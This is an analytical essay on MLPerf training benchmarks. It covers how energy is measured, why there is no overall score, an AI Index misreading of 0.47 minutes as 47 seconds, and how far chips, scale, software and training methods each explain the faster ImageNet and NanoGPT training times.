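Energy results also depend on which equipment is measured. Firmus measured the power of each server at the shelves that supply the racks, according to *Global leadership*, its own account of the v4.0 measurements. The servers sit in liquid, and Firmus reports that they perform about 30% better than air-cooled systems with the same H100 GPUs. The 30% is the vendor's figure, though MLCommons and other members reviewed the measurements behind it. The MLPerf measurements left out the rest of the data centre, such as the equipment that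 carries heat out of the building. If a data centre uses 1.4 units of energy for every unit its servers use, a run that takes 10 kilowatt-hours at the servers takes 14 in total.

One submitter's power measurements can't show whether its system is efficient, because there is nothing to compare them with. This was still a problem a year later in v5.0, when, according to Genkina, only Lenovo included a power measurement. In November 2026 Koparkar reported that Nvidia's new systems delivered more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. But that figure comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a separate benchmark that measures systems running AI agents, so it doesn't cover the energy used for training.

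For ImageNet, accelerator-minutes are the most practical substitute for energy, but only when comparing systems that use the same chip. A comparison between an A100 and a TPU v3 would be misleading because the two chips draw different amounts of power.

### Why MLPerf publishes no overall score

Mattson and colleagues object to giving each system a single score, first because no weighting of the tasks suits everyone, and the choice of weights can decide the winner. Suppose system A trains an image classifier in 20 minutes and a translation model in 80, while system B takes 40 and 30. The geometric mean is 40 minutes for A and about 35 for B, so B wins. If image classification counts three times as much as translation, A wins with 28 minutes to B's 37. A company that only classifies photographs would be better served by A, whatever the average is.

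Their second objection is that results are missing. Companies sometimes have good reasons to leave out tasks. A chip may be meant for only a few kinds of network, and some models can't be trained with the large minibatches that the biggest systems need. In v0.7, all of Huawei's results were for ImageNet, so it could not have received an overall score. Koparkar reports that in v6.1 only Nvidia's platform had results on every task, so a score that required all of them would have compared Nvidia's systems only with one another.

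A reader commenting on ServeTheHome's review complained that because companies can leave tasks out, they presumably enter only the ones they do well on, so the table doesn't show where a chip does badly. MLPerf's rules allow this, and the table doesn't explain its empty cells. But making the whole suite compulsory would probably shrink the field further. In v0.7, all 52 closed-division results for systems that companies could buy and install themselves came from Nvidia GPUs. ServeTheHome notes that to compete, a start-up already has to set aside many accelerators that it could otherwise lend to possible customers, and suggests a smaller version of the benchmark.

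## How widely the published results spread, round by round

MLPerf's results table has many empty cells, but for every row MLCommons publishes the submitter's name, a description of the system, the type and number of its processors and accelerators, the software framework and main hardware library, the training times, and links to further details and the code. Open-division rows can also include the model's name and notes from the submitter.

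The Technology Express describes a row from v1.0, the fastest among systems that customers could install themselves. Nvidia called the system dgxa100_n310_ngc21.05_mxnet, after its 310 DGX A100 servers, the May 2021 release of Nvidia's software, and the framework MXNet. The row lists 620 AMD processors and 2,480 A100 GPUs, or two and eight per server. System names can also mislead. In v2.0, Google entered a machine called tpu-v4-8192, which had 4,096 chips, according to AIwire (2022). Reading the number in the name as the chip count would make each chip seem half as fast as it was.

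The linked files give much more detail than the row. The system description covers the storage in each server, the network between servers and the version of every software library. Each run's log has time stamps for the main stages, the result of every accuracy test and the hyperparameters, so outsiders can work out how many epochs the run took, which the table leaves out. With the code, they can also try to repeat the run. For Nvidia's v0.5 ImageNet entry on a single DGX-1 server, repeating it takes about 300 gigabytes of disk space and two hours of preparation, and a run should reach the target in 134.6 minutes.

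If reviewers find that an entry breaks the rules, the submitter can fix it and resubmit before publication. Results can also be removed after publication, for example when a preview system is never resubmitted as an available one, and this can change the spread of results in an old round. According to ServeTheHome, all the preview systems in v0.7 trained on Intel's Xeon processors, some of them pre-production parts. Such systems are slow, so the round would have lost some of its slowest results if Intel had not entered them again as available ones. Figures that journalists took from a table on release day may therefore differ from those in the table today.

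The size of a round depends on what people count. A row in the results table can hold a time for every task, but most hold only one or two. The 76 rows of v0.7 held 138 results. For v4.0, ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA MLPerf Training V4.0 is Out and Very Boring* counts 89 rows, and AIwire (2024) reports more than 205 results. Kanter announced 650 results for v1.0, more than three times either of those result counts, so he was probably counting something else.

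### The ImageNet times from v0.5 to v4.0

The table below gives the fastest and slowest closed-division ImageNet times that companies and journalists reported for each round. A dash means they did not report that time.

| Round | Size of the whole round | Fastest time | Accelerators | Slowest reported time | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5, December 2018 | 3 submitters | 6.2 min | 640 V100 | 134.6 min | 8 V100 |
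| v0.6, July 2019 | 5 submitters, 63 entries | 1.28 min | 1,024 TPU v3 | 53 min | 16 V100 |
| v0.7, July 2020 | 9 submitters, 138 results | 0.47 min | 4,096 TPU v3 | 39.8 min | 8 A100 |
| v1.0, June 2021 | 650 results | 0.4 min (on-premise systems only) | 2,480 A100 | 27.4 min | 8 A100 |
| v1.1, December 2021 | – | – | – | about 29 min | 8 A100 |
| v2.0, June 2022 | – | 0.191 min | 4,096 TPU v4 | 2.67 min | 256 Graphcore IPUs |
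| v2.1, November 2022 | – | – | – | – | – |
| v3.0 and v3.1, 2023 | – | – | – | – | – |
| v4.0, June 2024 | 17 submitters, over 205 results | – | – | – | – |

The coverage doesn't include the number of ImageNet rows or their median time for any round, so a reader who wants these figures has to calculate them from MLCommons' interactive table.

The fast end of the table is more reliable than the slow end, because companies advertise records. The 53 minutes in v0.6 is NVIDIA's figure for a single server, and the single-server times for v0.7 and v1.0 can be calculated from per-accelerator times the company also published. Some entries were certainly slower than the slowest times listed. In v0.7, Google's cloud entry with eight V100s must have taken longer than NVIDIA's eight newer A100s. In v2.0, companies entered systems with as few as eight chips, which would have taken much longer than Graphcore's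 256.

The 29 minutes in v1.1 is an estimate for Nvidia's eight-GPU server. Graphcore's 16-chip system took 28.3 minutes, and BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022) reports that it beat the Nvidia server by nearly a minute. The article also reports that Graphcore's 256-chip system took 3 minutes and 48 seconds, the fourth-fastest time on ImageNet. Only three systems were faster, so the median was above 3.8 minutes unless the round had hardly any ImageNet entries. The fastest systems of that period took well under one minute, so a record time is a poor guide to a typical one.

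### AI Index and the 47 seconds

Stanford's 2021 AI Index used these results to claim that the best ImageNet training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, and that the variance between entries shrank.

The 6.2 minutes is right. Nvidia's 80-server entry in v0.5 was 21.6 times as fast as its single server, and 134.6 ÷ 21.6 = 6.2.

The 47 seconds is almost certainly a misreading of 0.47 minutes, which is 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues list ResNet-50 on Google's 4,096 chips at 0.48 minutes with TensorFlow and 0.47 with JAX. They say their four fastest models took 16 to 28 seconds, and the upper figure matches the JAX result. Google's Jeff Dean also tweeted at the time that ResNet-50 was one of four models the company could train in under 30 seconds, as Synced (2020) reported.

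Counting only systems on sale would also give a number near 47 seconds, because Nvidia's fastest v0.7 entry took 0.76 minutes, or 45.6 seconds. But that rounds to 46, and the entry ran on GPUs, while AI Index attributes the best results of 2019 and 2020 to Google's TPUs.

The error makes progress look slower than it was. Going from 6.2 minutes to 47 seconds is a 7.9-fold improvement, but the true improvement was 13.2-fold. The error also affects comparisons with the 2020 record. The 14 hours that one V100 would need in 2019 is about 1,800 times that record, not 1,100 times.

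MLPerf publishes times in decimal minutes, which are easy to convert wrongly to seconds. The Technology Express made this mistake a few months after AI Index did, when it wrote that Nvidia's 2,480 GPUs had finished in 40 seconds. Nvidia lists the time as 0.4 minutes, which is 24 seconds.

AI Index kept the series in its next edition. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) puts the improvement in image-classification training times since 2018 at 94.4%. If the starting point is still 6.2 minutes, the best time had become

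6.2 × (1 − 0.944) = 0.35 minutes

or 21 seconds. This fits the other results of the period, since it lies between the 0.4 minutes of Nvidia's v1.0 entry and the 0.319 minutes of its v2.0 entry. So the 2022 edition probably took its times in minutes throughout. Its chart of the best MLPerf times, which covers several tasks, has minutes as its unit. But anyone who joins the two editions' figures would see the best time drop from 47 seconds to 21 between 2020 and 2021, more than twofold, when it really went from 28 to 21.

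The same edition reports that the cost of training an image classifier fell by 63.6% over the same period. Training time fell about 18-fold while cost fell less than threefold, which suggests that much of the speedup came from using more hardware at once.

### Why the variance in minutes shrinks by itself

AI Index doesn't define what it means by variance. In statistics, the variance of a set of times is the average squared distance from their mean:

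variance = average of (time − mean time)²

Measured this way, the spread falls when every system speeds up by the same factor, even though the ratios between their times stay the same. Suppose four systems take 40, 10, 4 and 2 minutes. The mean is 14 minutes, the squared distances from it are 676, 16, 100 and 144, and the variance is 234. A year later, every system is twice as fast, and the times are 20, 5, 2 and 1 minutes. The mean is now 7 minutes and the variance is 58.5, a quarter of what it was, but the slowest system still takes 20 times as long as the fastest.

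If all training times fall by a factor of k, their variance falls by a factor of k². The best ImageNet time fell 13.2-fold between December 2018 and July 2020. If all the other times had fallen by the same factor, the variance would have fallen about 174-fold without any change in the systems' relative speeds.

Testing whether the field is converging requires a measure that a general speed-up doesn't change. The simplest is the ratio of the slowest time to the fastest, although a single odd entry can distort it. The ratio between the first- and third-quartile times is less sensitive to outliers, but calculating it requires the whole table. The coefficient of variation also works, and in the example it is 1.09 in both years.

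As a rough version of this test, the next table compares the reported ImageNet times of the single server and the fastest system in each of the first four rounds.

| Round | Gap between the two times | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|
| v0.5 | 128 min | 22 |
| v0.6 | 52 min | 41 |
| v0.7 | 39 min | 85 |
| v1.0 | 27 min | 68 |

The gap in minutes shrank in every round. If the two systems in each row were the whole field, the variance would have fallen more than tenfold, from about 4,100 in v0.5 to about 390 in v0.7. AI Index's claim is therefore probably true of minutes, but the ratio of the slowest reported time to the fastest nearly quadrupled over the same three rounds. The ratio fell in v1.0, but that figure leaves out research systems, which included the fastest system in v0.7.

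The fastest and slowest systems don't represent a whole round, and the results between them may have moved closer together while those two moved apart. insideHPC's *Google Cloud and NVIDIA Set New Training Records on MLPerf v0.6 Benchmark* (2019) notes that v0.6 also changed how overheads were timed, which lowered times especially on larger systems. Some of the rise from 22 to 41 may therefore come from the rule change rather than the systems.

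### The mix of large and small systems

Most of the spread comes from system size, because the same table includes a cluster of 4,096 chips and a single server with eight. The distribution therefore depends on how many systems of each size companies choose to enter.

Suppose that every eight-GPU server takes 40 minutes and every large cluster takes 0.8 minutes, and that these times don't change from year to year. The table shows three possible rounds of ten entries.

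| Servers | Clusters | Median time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 40 min | 138 |
| 5 | 5 | 20.4 min | 384 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.8 min | 138 |

The median falls 50-fold from the top row to the bottom row, although no system has improved. The variance is highest in the middle row and the same in the top and bottom rows. The ratio of slowest to fastest is 50 in all three rows.

In v0.6, the second round, Google entered a full pod of 1,024 TPU v3 chips for the first time. It told AIwire that the extra scale and better software had improved its results by up to 62 times. Across MLPerf's tasks, the number of chips behind the fastest entry rose 5.5-fold on average between v0.5 and v0.6, while the best times on 16 chips improved only 1.3-fold. A chart of all the entries mixes gains from using more chips with gains at a fixed number of chips.

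Counting accelerator-minutes removes much of the effect of size. AIwire's figures for four ImageNet entries in v2.0 show how much difference this makes:

| System in v2.0 | Accelerators | Time | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 4,096 | 0.191 min | 782 |
| Google TPU v4 | 3,456 | 0.230 min | 795 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,216 | 0.319 min | 1,345 |
| Graphcore Bow IPU | 256 | 2.672 min | 684 |

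The slowest system takes 14 times as long as the fastest, but the highest figure in accelerator-minutes is twice the lowest. Graphcore moves from last place to first when systems are ranked by accelerator-minutes instead of time. The two Google entries differ by 1.6%, which is less than the noise in a published ImageNet time.

The same calculation for the pairs from the first four rounds gives these results:

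| Round | Single server | Fastest system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 | 1,080 accelerator-minutes | 3,970 | 3.7 |
| v0.6 | 850 | 1,310 | 1.5 |
| v0.7 | 318 | 1,930 | 6.1 |
| v1.0 | 219 | 990 | 4.5 |

The ratios of 22 to 85 have become 1.5 to 6.1, with no steady trend across rounds. The remaining gap comes partly from scale, since big systems need more epochs and spend more time communicating, and partly from differences between chips. The high ratio in v0.7 comes from comparing Nvidia's new A100s with Google's older TPU v3s. In v0.5 and v1.0, both systems in the pair used the same type of GPU.

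Accelerator-minutes can also mislead, because they weight every chip equally. Companies divide their hardware into chips differently, and a chip that costs five times as much as another should be faster. The number of accelerators can be ambiguous too. AIwire's *Nvidia Leads Alpha MLPerf AI Benchmarking Round* reports that in v0.5 Google trained on 16 TPU v3 chips but tested accuracy on four older TPUs, so the system has 16 or 20 accelerators, depending on whether those four are included.

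Comparing systems with equal numbers of chips would be better, but few such matches are available. For v2.0, Nvidia published a chart of per-chip speed, which it noted was not a primary MLPerf metric. The chart's ImageNet entries had 8 chips (Inspur and Intel's subsidiary Habana), 16 (Graphcore) and 3,456 (Google), so Nvidia had to scale each one to the nearest competitor of similar size.

The comparisons that do exist show modest gaps:

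- In v0.5, Google set its 16 TPUs against an Nvidia server with 16 V100s on ImageNet and two other tasks, and claimed a chip-for-chip advantage of 19%.
- In v0.7, ServeTheHome judged that 512 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips performed about as well as 256 of Google's TPU v4, a twofold difference per chip.
- In v4.0, six Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 cards trained ResNet about 37% faster than six AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards. Both are consumer graphics cards, made mainly for games.

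Training times differed by a factor of two or less among systems of similar size, and by a factor of 20 to 85 across whole rounds. The three gaps don't narrow steadily over the years, but they are weak evidence about a trend because they compare different chips for different buyers.

### Shared practice or a changing set of entrants

AI Index suggests that the shorter, more similar times reflect broader trends in AI, in which large-scale training is better understood and people share more of their best practices and infrastructure.

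This explanation has some merit, since open code and borrowed hyperparameters let firms that began with poor settings catch up. But AI Index doesn't test it, and the entries could become more alike simply because more of them use the same hardware.

Of the 55 rows with Nvidia GPUs in v0.7, 40 were for Nvidia's own DGX systems. By Nvidia's count, the company and its partners made more than three quarters of the submissions in v1.0, and its partners made more than 90% of those in v1.1. Server makers who buy the same GPUs and run the same Nvidia software will get similar times. Their similar times reflect a practice shared among one supplier's customers and don't show that different approaches to training have converged.

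The spread in a round also partly reflects which system sizes a few large companies wanted to advertise, because a company with 20 entries counts 20 times as much in the distribution as a company with one.

The best time can also get worse from one round to the next without any machine becoming slower, because companies do not enter every round. Google had the fastest ImageNet entry in v0.7 but did not enter the closed division in v1.1, an Nvidia director told AIwire (2021). It returned in v2.0 with the two fastest of the four times that AIwire lists. Google, Graphcore and Baidu did not enter v2.1, according to the technology blog The Eponymous Pickle (2022). Without Google's entries, the best v2.0 time in the table would be 67% longer, at 0.319 minutes (Nvidia) instead of 0.191.

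Companies' stated reasons for staying out of MLPerf have little to do with sharing good practice. In 2020, Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip maker Cerebras, told ServeTheHome that his company was concentrating on trials with customers. Graphcore and Habana also missed that round but entered the next one. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021) welcomed their entry as a sign that more AI chip makers might follow.

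Four years later, AMD's main data-centre chip, the MI300, was missing from v4.0, and so were Cerebras and Amazon's training chips. AMD was not among the 17 submitters, and its consumer cards probably got in through tiny corp, a start-up that did submit. When a reader asked ServeTheHome why vendors stayed out, the site's reviewer replied that he had asked them many times, and they had told him that they could sell their chips without MLPerf and preferred to spend their engineers' time on customers. He added that vendors that do enter pick the tasks on which they expect to do very well or that will help them sell. Another reader called this naive and said that AMD stayed out because it would lose.

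If companies stay out of MLPerf because they are busy, the missing systems could be fast or slow, and the published spread may still be roughly right. If they stay out because they expect to lose, the missing systems are mostly slow, and the hardware on sale varies more in speed than the table suggests. We can't tell from the results which explanation is true, because MLPerf has no record of the systems that nobody entered.

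Comparing systems with the same hardware could test whether companies adopted each other's methods. Many companies entered servers with eight A100 GPUs, and the A100 appeared in several rounds from v0.7 on. If the ratio of the slower servers' training times to the fastest time fell from round to round, the slower companies were learning from the faster ones, because neither the chip nor the size of the system had changed. The comparison would have to follow the same companies throughout so that new entrants didn't distort the result. All the necessary times, system descriptions and logs are public.

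## How much of the speed-up comes from chips, software, algorithms and scale

A published training time combines the effects of faster chips, larger systems, better software and better training methods. To separate these effects, one has to compare results in which some of the causes stayed the same.

### Two rounds on the same hardware

The first two rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, come closest to such a comparison because the underlying hardware did not change between them. Mattson and colleagues compared the fastest 16-chip entries on the five tasks the rounds shared and found an average speed-up of 1.3 times, which neither newer chips nor more of them can explain. The figure probably understates what software contributed, because MLPerf had raised the targets for three of the five tasks, including ImageNet. LARS, which v0.6 allowed on ImageNet, should have made little difference because 16 chips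 don't need very large minibatches.

Nvidia's single-server ImageNet results fit this average. On the same type of GPU, the V100, they fell from 1,080 accelerator-minutes in v0.5 to 850 in v0.6, a 1.27-fold improvement.

The number of chips behind the fastest results rose 5.5-fold, a figure Mattson and colleagues call an average in their text and a maximum in a caption. On ImageNet it rose only from 640 V100s to 1,024 TPUs. Because the type of chip also changed, Nvidia's entries make a better comparison. Nvidia's fastest time fell from 6.2 minutes on 640 V100s to 1.33 minutes on 1,536, which is 4.7 times as fast with 2.4 times as many GPUs, or 1.9 times the speed per GPU.

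The big cluster's speed-up is well above the 1.27 on single servers, probably because the cluster had more communication time to cut. LARS and the new allowance for start-up time also helped large systems most.

### The ImageNet record from v0.5 to v0.7

Between v0.5 and v0.7 the record time fell 13.2-fold. The simplest way to remove the effect of scale is to divide the speed-up by the growth in the number of accelerators.

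| Rounds | Speed-up | Growth in accelerators | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5 to v0.6 | 4.8× | 1.6× (640 to 1,024) | 3.0× |
| v0.6 to v0.7 | 2.7× | 4.0× (1,024 to 4,096) | 0.7× |
| v0.5 to v0.7 | 13.2× | 6.4× (640 to 4,096) | 2.1× |

Each accelerator's contribution doubled over the whole period, but all of that gain came in the first step. In the second step, Google quadrupled the number of TPU v3 chips, and each chip contributed about a third less.

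The number of epochs helps to explain the remainder. Coleman and colleagues found that the v0.5 record run took 82 epochs of 4.6 seconds each. Google's run in v0.7 took 88 epochs of about 0.32 seconds. The speed-up therefore splits into three factors:

13.2 = 6.4 (accelerators) × 2.2 (images per second per accelerator) × 0.93 (epochs)

The last factor is below 1 because the later run processed 7% more images, partly to reach a higher target. So a training method that learns from fewer images can't explain the rest of the speed-up.

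The rest of the speed-up didn't come from a new generation of chips, since Google had already entered TPU v3 chips in v0.5. In that round, a V100 processed about 1,250 images per second in a single server but only about 440 in the 80-server cluster. A TPU v3 in Google's 0.47-minute run processed about 975. The rest of the speed-up therefore came mostly from Google's machine losing less speed to communication than the V100 cluster did. Some of that improvement came from the custom network that joins Google's chips and some from its software, but the published times don't show how much came from each, because Google built both for the same machine.

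Dividing by the number of chips also gives an upper limit on the contribution of scale, because it assumes that 6.4 times as many chips make training 6.4 times as fast. In v0.5, 80 times as many servers made Nvidia's training 21.6 times as fast, and Google's fourfold increase made its training 2.7 times as fast. In both cases, each doubling of the system made training about 1.6 times as fast. At that rate, 6.4 times as many chips would make training only 3.7 times as fast, leaving a factor of 3.6 for everything else. Scale therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 4 to 6 in the 13.2-fold speed-up, and the other causes for a factor of 2 to 4.

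### What a new chip adds

MLCommons reports that the fastest results on the five unchanged tasks improved 2.7-fold on average between v0.6 and v0.7, and credits hardware, software and system scale together. The ImageNet record also improved 2.7-fold, but the new record used the same type of chip as the previous record and four times as many of them.

Google's comparison at a fixed scale better isolates the chip's contribution. Kumar reports that 64 of the new TPU v4 chips trained 2.7 times as fast, on average, as 64 TPU v3 chips had in v0.6. The new chip multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training, at more than twice the speed. Its faster memory, its better connections and a year of software work therefore account for a factor of at most 1.35.

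Nvidia's change of chip brought a similar gain. Training on ImageNet took 850 accelerator-minutes on a single server with V100s in v0.6 and 318 on one with A100s in v0.7, a 2.7-fold reduction. In v1.0 Nvidia's A100 server took 27.4 minutes, down from 39.8 in v0.7, so better software and settings made the same chip 1.45 times as fast within a year.

### Better training methods

In the closed division, a better training method can affect the times only through the parts that submitters may change. With minibatches of about 4,000 images, LARS and better settings cut the number of epochs from about 64 in v0.5 to 44 in v0.7, even though the accuracy target was higher. The record run lost that saving because it used a much larger minibatch.

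The open division allows many more changes to how a model is trained. In v2.0, MosaicML, a start-up that sold more efficient training methods, entered ResNet-50 twice on eight A100s. Shah, Khudia and Tang report in *MosaicML Satisfies the Need for Speed with MLPerf Results* that the baseline took 110.5 minutes and the second entry took 23.8. The second entry used the same network but trained it differently, for example by starting with small images, as fast.ai had in DAWNBench.

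NVIDIA's closed-division entry on the same hardware took 28.7 minutes, slightly longer than its server had taken a year earlier in v1.0. Further software work had evidently stopped reducing training time for this chip and task, but MosaicML beat NVIDIA's time by 17% with a better method.

With its methods, MosaicML therefore trained 4.6 times as fast as its own baseline and 1.2 times as fast as NVIDIA's entry. The baseline was slow because it used PyTorch instead of MXNet, the framework behind NVIDIA's entry, and hyperparameters common in research instead of ones tuned for the benchmark. The larger figure is a fair estimate of the speed-up for someone starting from ordinary research code. The smaller one probably understates what the methods could add to NVIDIA's code, since MosaicML started from a slower program. Multiplying the gains from NVIDIA's tuning and MosaicML's methods would be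 too optimistic, because the two probably remove some of the same work. Shah and colleagues left combining them for later.

### Measures that isolate the training method

Other projects measure better training methods more directly. They differ in what they hold constant:

| Measure | Held constant | Free to change | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf closed division | Data, network, accuracy | Chips and their number, software, minibatch size | Time |
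| Computation to match AlexNet | Data, accuracy | Network, training method | Arithmetic operations |
| AlgoPerf | Data, networks, accuracy, chips | Training algorithm | Time |
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | Data, loss, chips | Network, training algorithm, software | Time |
| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | Data, network, loss, examples per update | Optimizer, its settings, starting weights | Updates |

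#### Computation to match AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much arithmetic later networks needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the images per epoch and by the number of epochs needed to reach that accuracy. Because they counted operations, the result does not depend on chip speed.

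By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations to train than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer epochs and half as many operations per epoch. GoogLeNet, from 2014, took 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, so it needed 4.3 times fewer operations overall.

The 44-fold gain depends on some choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule also often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4, with little effect on their final accuracy. On the other hand, Hernandez and Brown did little tuning of the newer networks for this low accuracy target, and their method leaves out the work that made AlexNet possible.

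Their second comparison is closer to MLPerf's task. EfficientNet, four years after ResNet-50, needed 10 times fewer operations to reach the same accuracy. None of this gain can appear in the closed division, where everyone has to train ResNet-50. Counting operations, on the other hand, misses gains from performing them faster. The v0.7 record run finished 13 times sooner than the v0.5 one, but used slightly more operations because it processed more images.

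#### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, from MLCommons' working group on training algorithms, lets competitors change only the training algorithm, such as the optimizer, the order of the data or the minibatch size. Everyone runs on the same machine. In one track, the organisers try several hyperparameter settings for each task and count the best. In the self-tuning track, one configuration has to work on every task, and the measured time includes any search for better settings, which MLPerf's measured time leaves out.

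*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that in the first competition, five submissions beat the baseline on the first track, but only the winner was competitive on the second, self-tuning track. Distributed Shampoo won the first track and Schedule-Free AdamW the second, according to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the next set of self-tuning results.

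This time there were 13 submissions and nine tasks. One task is ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a target of 77.4% top-1 accuracy, 1.5 points above MLPerf's. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks. Second place went to what was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, an optimizer published in 2019. For people who lack the resources to tune, the newest methods were evidently not much better than AdamW.

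Software affects even AlgoPerf's results. The same algorithm reached its targets on different tasks depending on whether it was written in PyTorch or JAX, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to differences in speed between the two. The choice of target also affects the rankings. Muon, an optimizer from 2024, ranked sixth but would have ranked first if the targets had been 12% easier. AlgoPerf can't yet show a trend over time, because the organisers replaced the eight V100s of the first competition with four A100s and adjusted the time limits.

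#### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open race to train a language model of about 124 million weights on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. A run ends when the loss on held-out text falls to 3.28, meaning the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 3.8%. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up on the same number and type of chips.

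The speedrun records have several causes, but the chips are not one of them. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. Introducing Muon cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a group of changes to the network cut it from 22.3 to 15.2, and upgrading PyTorch alone cut it from 13.1 to 12.0. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, which estimates the arithmetic behind each record, attributes nearly all of the speed-up to fewer operations and only a factor of about 1.1 to better use of the chips. The ImageNet record came instead from much faster processing, even though it required processing 7% more images. One reason for the difference is that the speedrun's first program already used highly optimized software.

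The speedrun's 31-fold gain in under two years doesn't show how fast training methods improve, because, according to METR, its first 20 records came mostly from using or adapting published techniques. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3.0, and ones invented in the speedrun for 1.6. Spread over the seven years since OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model the speedrun imitates, the gain is about 1.6 times a year.

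Progress has also been uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by the autumn. Most records in that period cut the time by only one or two percent. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a single idea, giving the model hints looked up from n-grams (short runs of tokens). That sixfold gain is larger than all earlier gains since the start of 2025 combined, and it brings the total speed-up since May 2024 to about 400-fold.

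Such a jump is possible because the main track fixes the target loss but lets entrants change the network. On the optimizer track the network is fixed too, and the score is the number of updates, so neither faster software nor a better network can help. Progress there has been much slower. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 GPU-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 updates to 2,930. By August, according to *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026), the record was 2,690, or 10% below the agents' starting point.

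These runs are tiny by industry standards, and methods that win them may not work on larger models. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite research in which the Muon optimizer did best in short runs but others overtook it in longer ones. Some methods do carry over, though. METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large language models, adopted Muon, which came out of the speedrun.

### Falling costs in dollars

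The cost of a run is closer to what users care about than its training time, but it depends on even more factors. AI Index reports that the cost of training to DAWNBench's ImageNet target fell from about $1,100 in October 2017 to $7.43 in 2020, a factor of about 150. Hernandez and Brown report a fall from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The two series probably start from the two entries that DAWNBench's organisers supplied. Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 figure to September 2017, two months before the contest began, so they presumably meant 2018.

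AI Index credits better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, and Hernandez and Brown add faster chips and better use of them. Lower hourly prices can't explain the saving, because the winning machine cost about $20.60 an hour ($7.43 for 21 minutes and 38 seconds), while the original entries, which ran for at least ten days, cost less than $10 an hour. The newer machine did far more work per dollar. The network also changed from ResNet-152 to the much smaller ResNet-50. MLPerf's closed division would not have allowed that change, and DAWNBench's costs don't show how much of the saving came from it.

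Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that by January 2026 a model with a higher score on a group of language tests cost about $73 to train. The cost fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

*Measuring the dark energy of ai progress* breaks down an earlier part of the fall in training cost, from $43,000–50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. The price of a calculation fell about 10-fold, and better use of better data cut the number of calculations about 3-fold. The post attributes the remaining factor of a little over 2 to better use of the chips. This last figure is weak because the post's estimates of prices and of the original training could be off by a factor of four.

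### Comparisons with Moore's law

People often use Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a yardstick for computer speed. BINUS University's 2022 article on MLPerf was titled *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law*. Between December 2018 and June 2022, the best ImageNet time fell from 6.2 minutes to 0.191, a 32-fold gain, while doubling every two years would give a 3.4-fold gain. But the later system had 6.4 times as many chips, so the gain per chip was 5.1-fold, and part of that came from recovering speed that the first cluster had wasted.

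In 2020, Kumar wrote that one of MLPerf's models had taken more than three weeks to train on the best accelerator available in 2015, and that Google's machine now trained it "almost five orders of magnitude faster". Three weeks is about 1.8 million seconds, so a 30-second run is about 60,000 times as fast. But Google used 2,048 or 4,096 chips for these runs, and the 2015 run used one accelerator. Dividing by the number of chips leaves a gain of 15 to 30 times per chip in five years, which is still more than the 5.7 times that Moore's law would give.

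The fairest comparison with Moore's law uses systems of the same size. Nvidia's eight-GPU server took 134.6 minutes in v0.5 and 27.4 in v1.0, so it became 4.9 times as fast in two and a half years, while doubling every two years would give 2.4. Training on a fixed number of chips therefore outpaced Moore's law by about a factor of two, partly because of software. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the chips were released three years apart, the V100 in 2017 and the A100 in 2020, and doubling every two years over that period gives 2.8.

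The A100 was also more expensive. At the hourly prices Stanford DAWN assumed for its 2020 cost comparison, one of which was an estimate, the v0.5 run would cost about $45 and the v1.0 run about $22. The cost roughly halved, a slightly smaller improvement than Moore's law would give.

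## Comparing years after the tasks change

The fastest ImageNet time in June 2022 was 0.191 minutes, on 4,096 of Google's chips, for training ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights. In June 2026, the fastest time on the largest model in MLPerf's suite was 2.02 minutes, on 8,192 of Nvidia's chips, for a small part of the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. Because the tasks differ, the second time doesn't show that training became slower, although it is more than ten times as long and was set on twice as many chips. Anyone who wants to follow training times past 2024 has to account for this change of task.

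### Why MLPerf retires tasks

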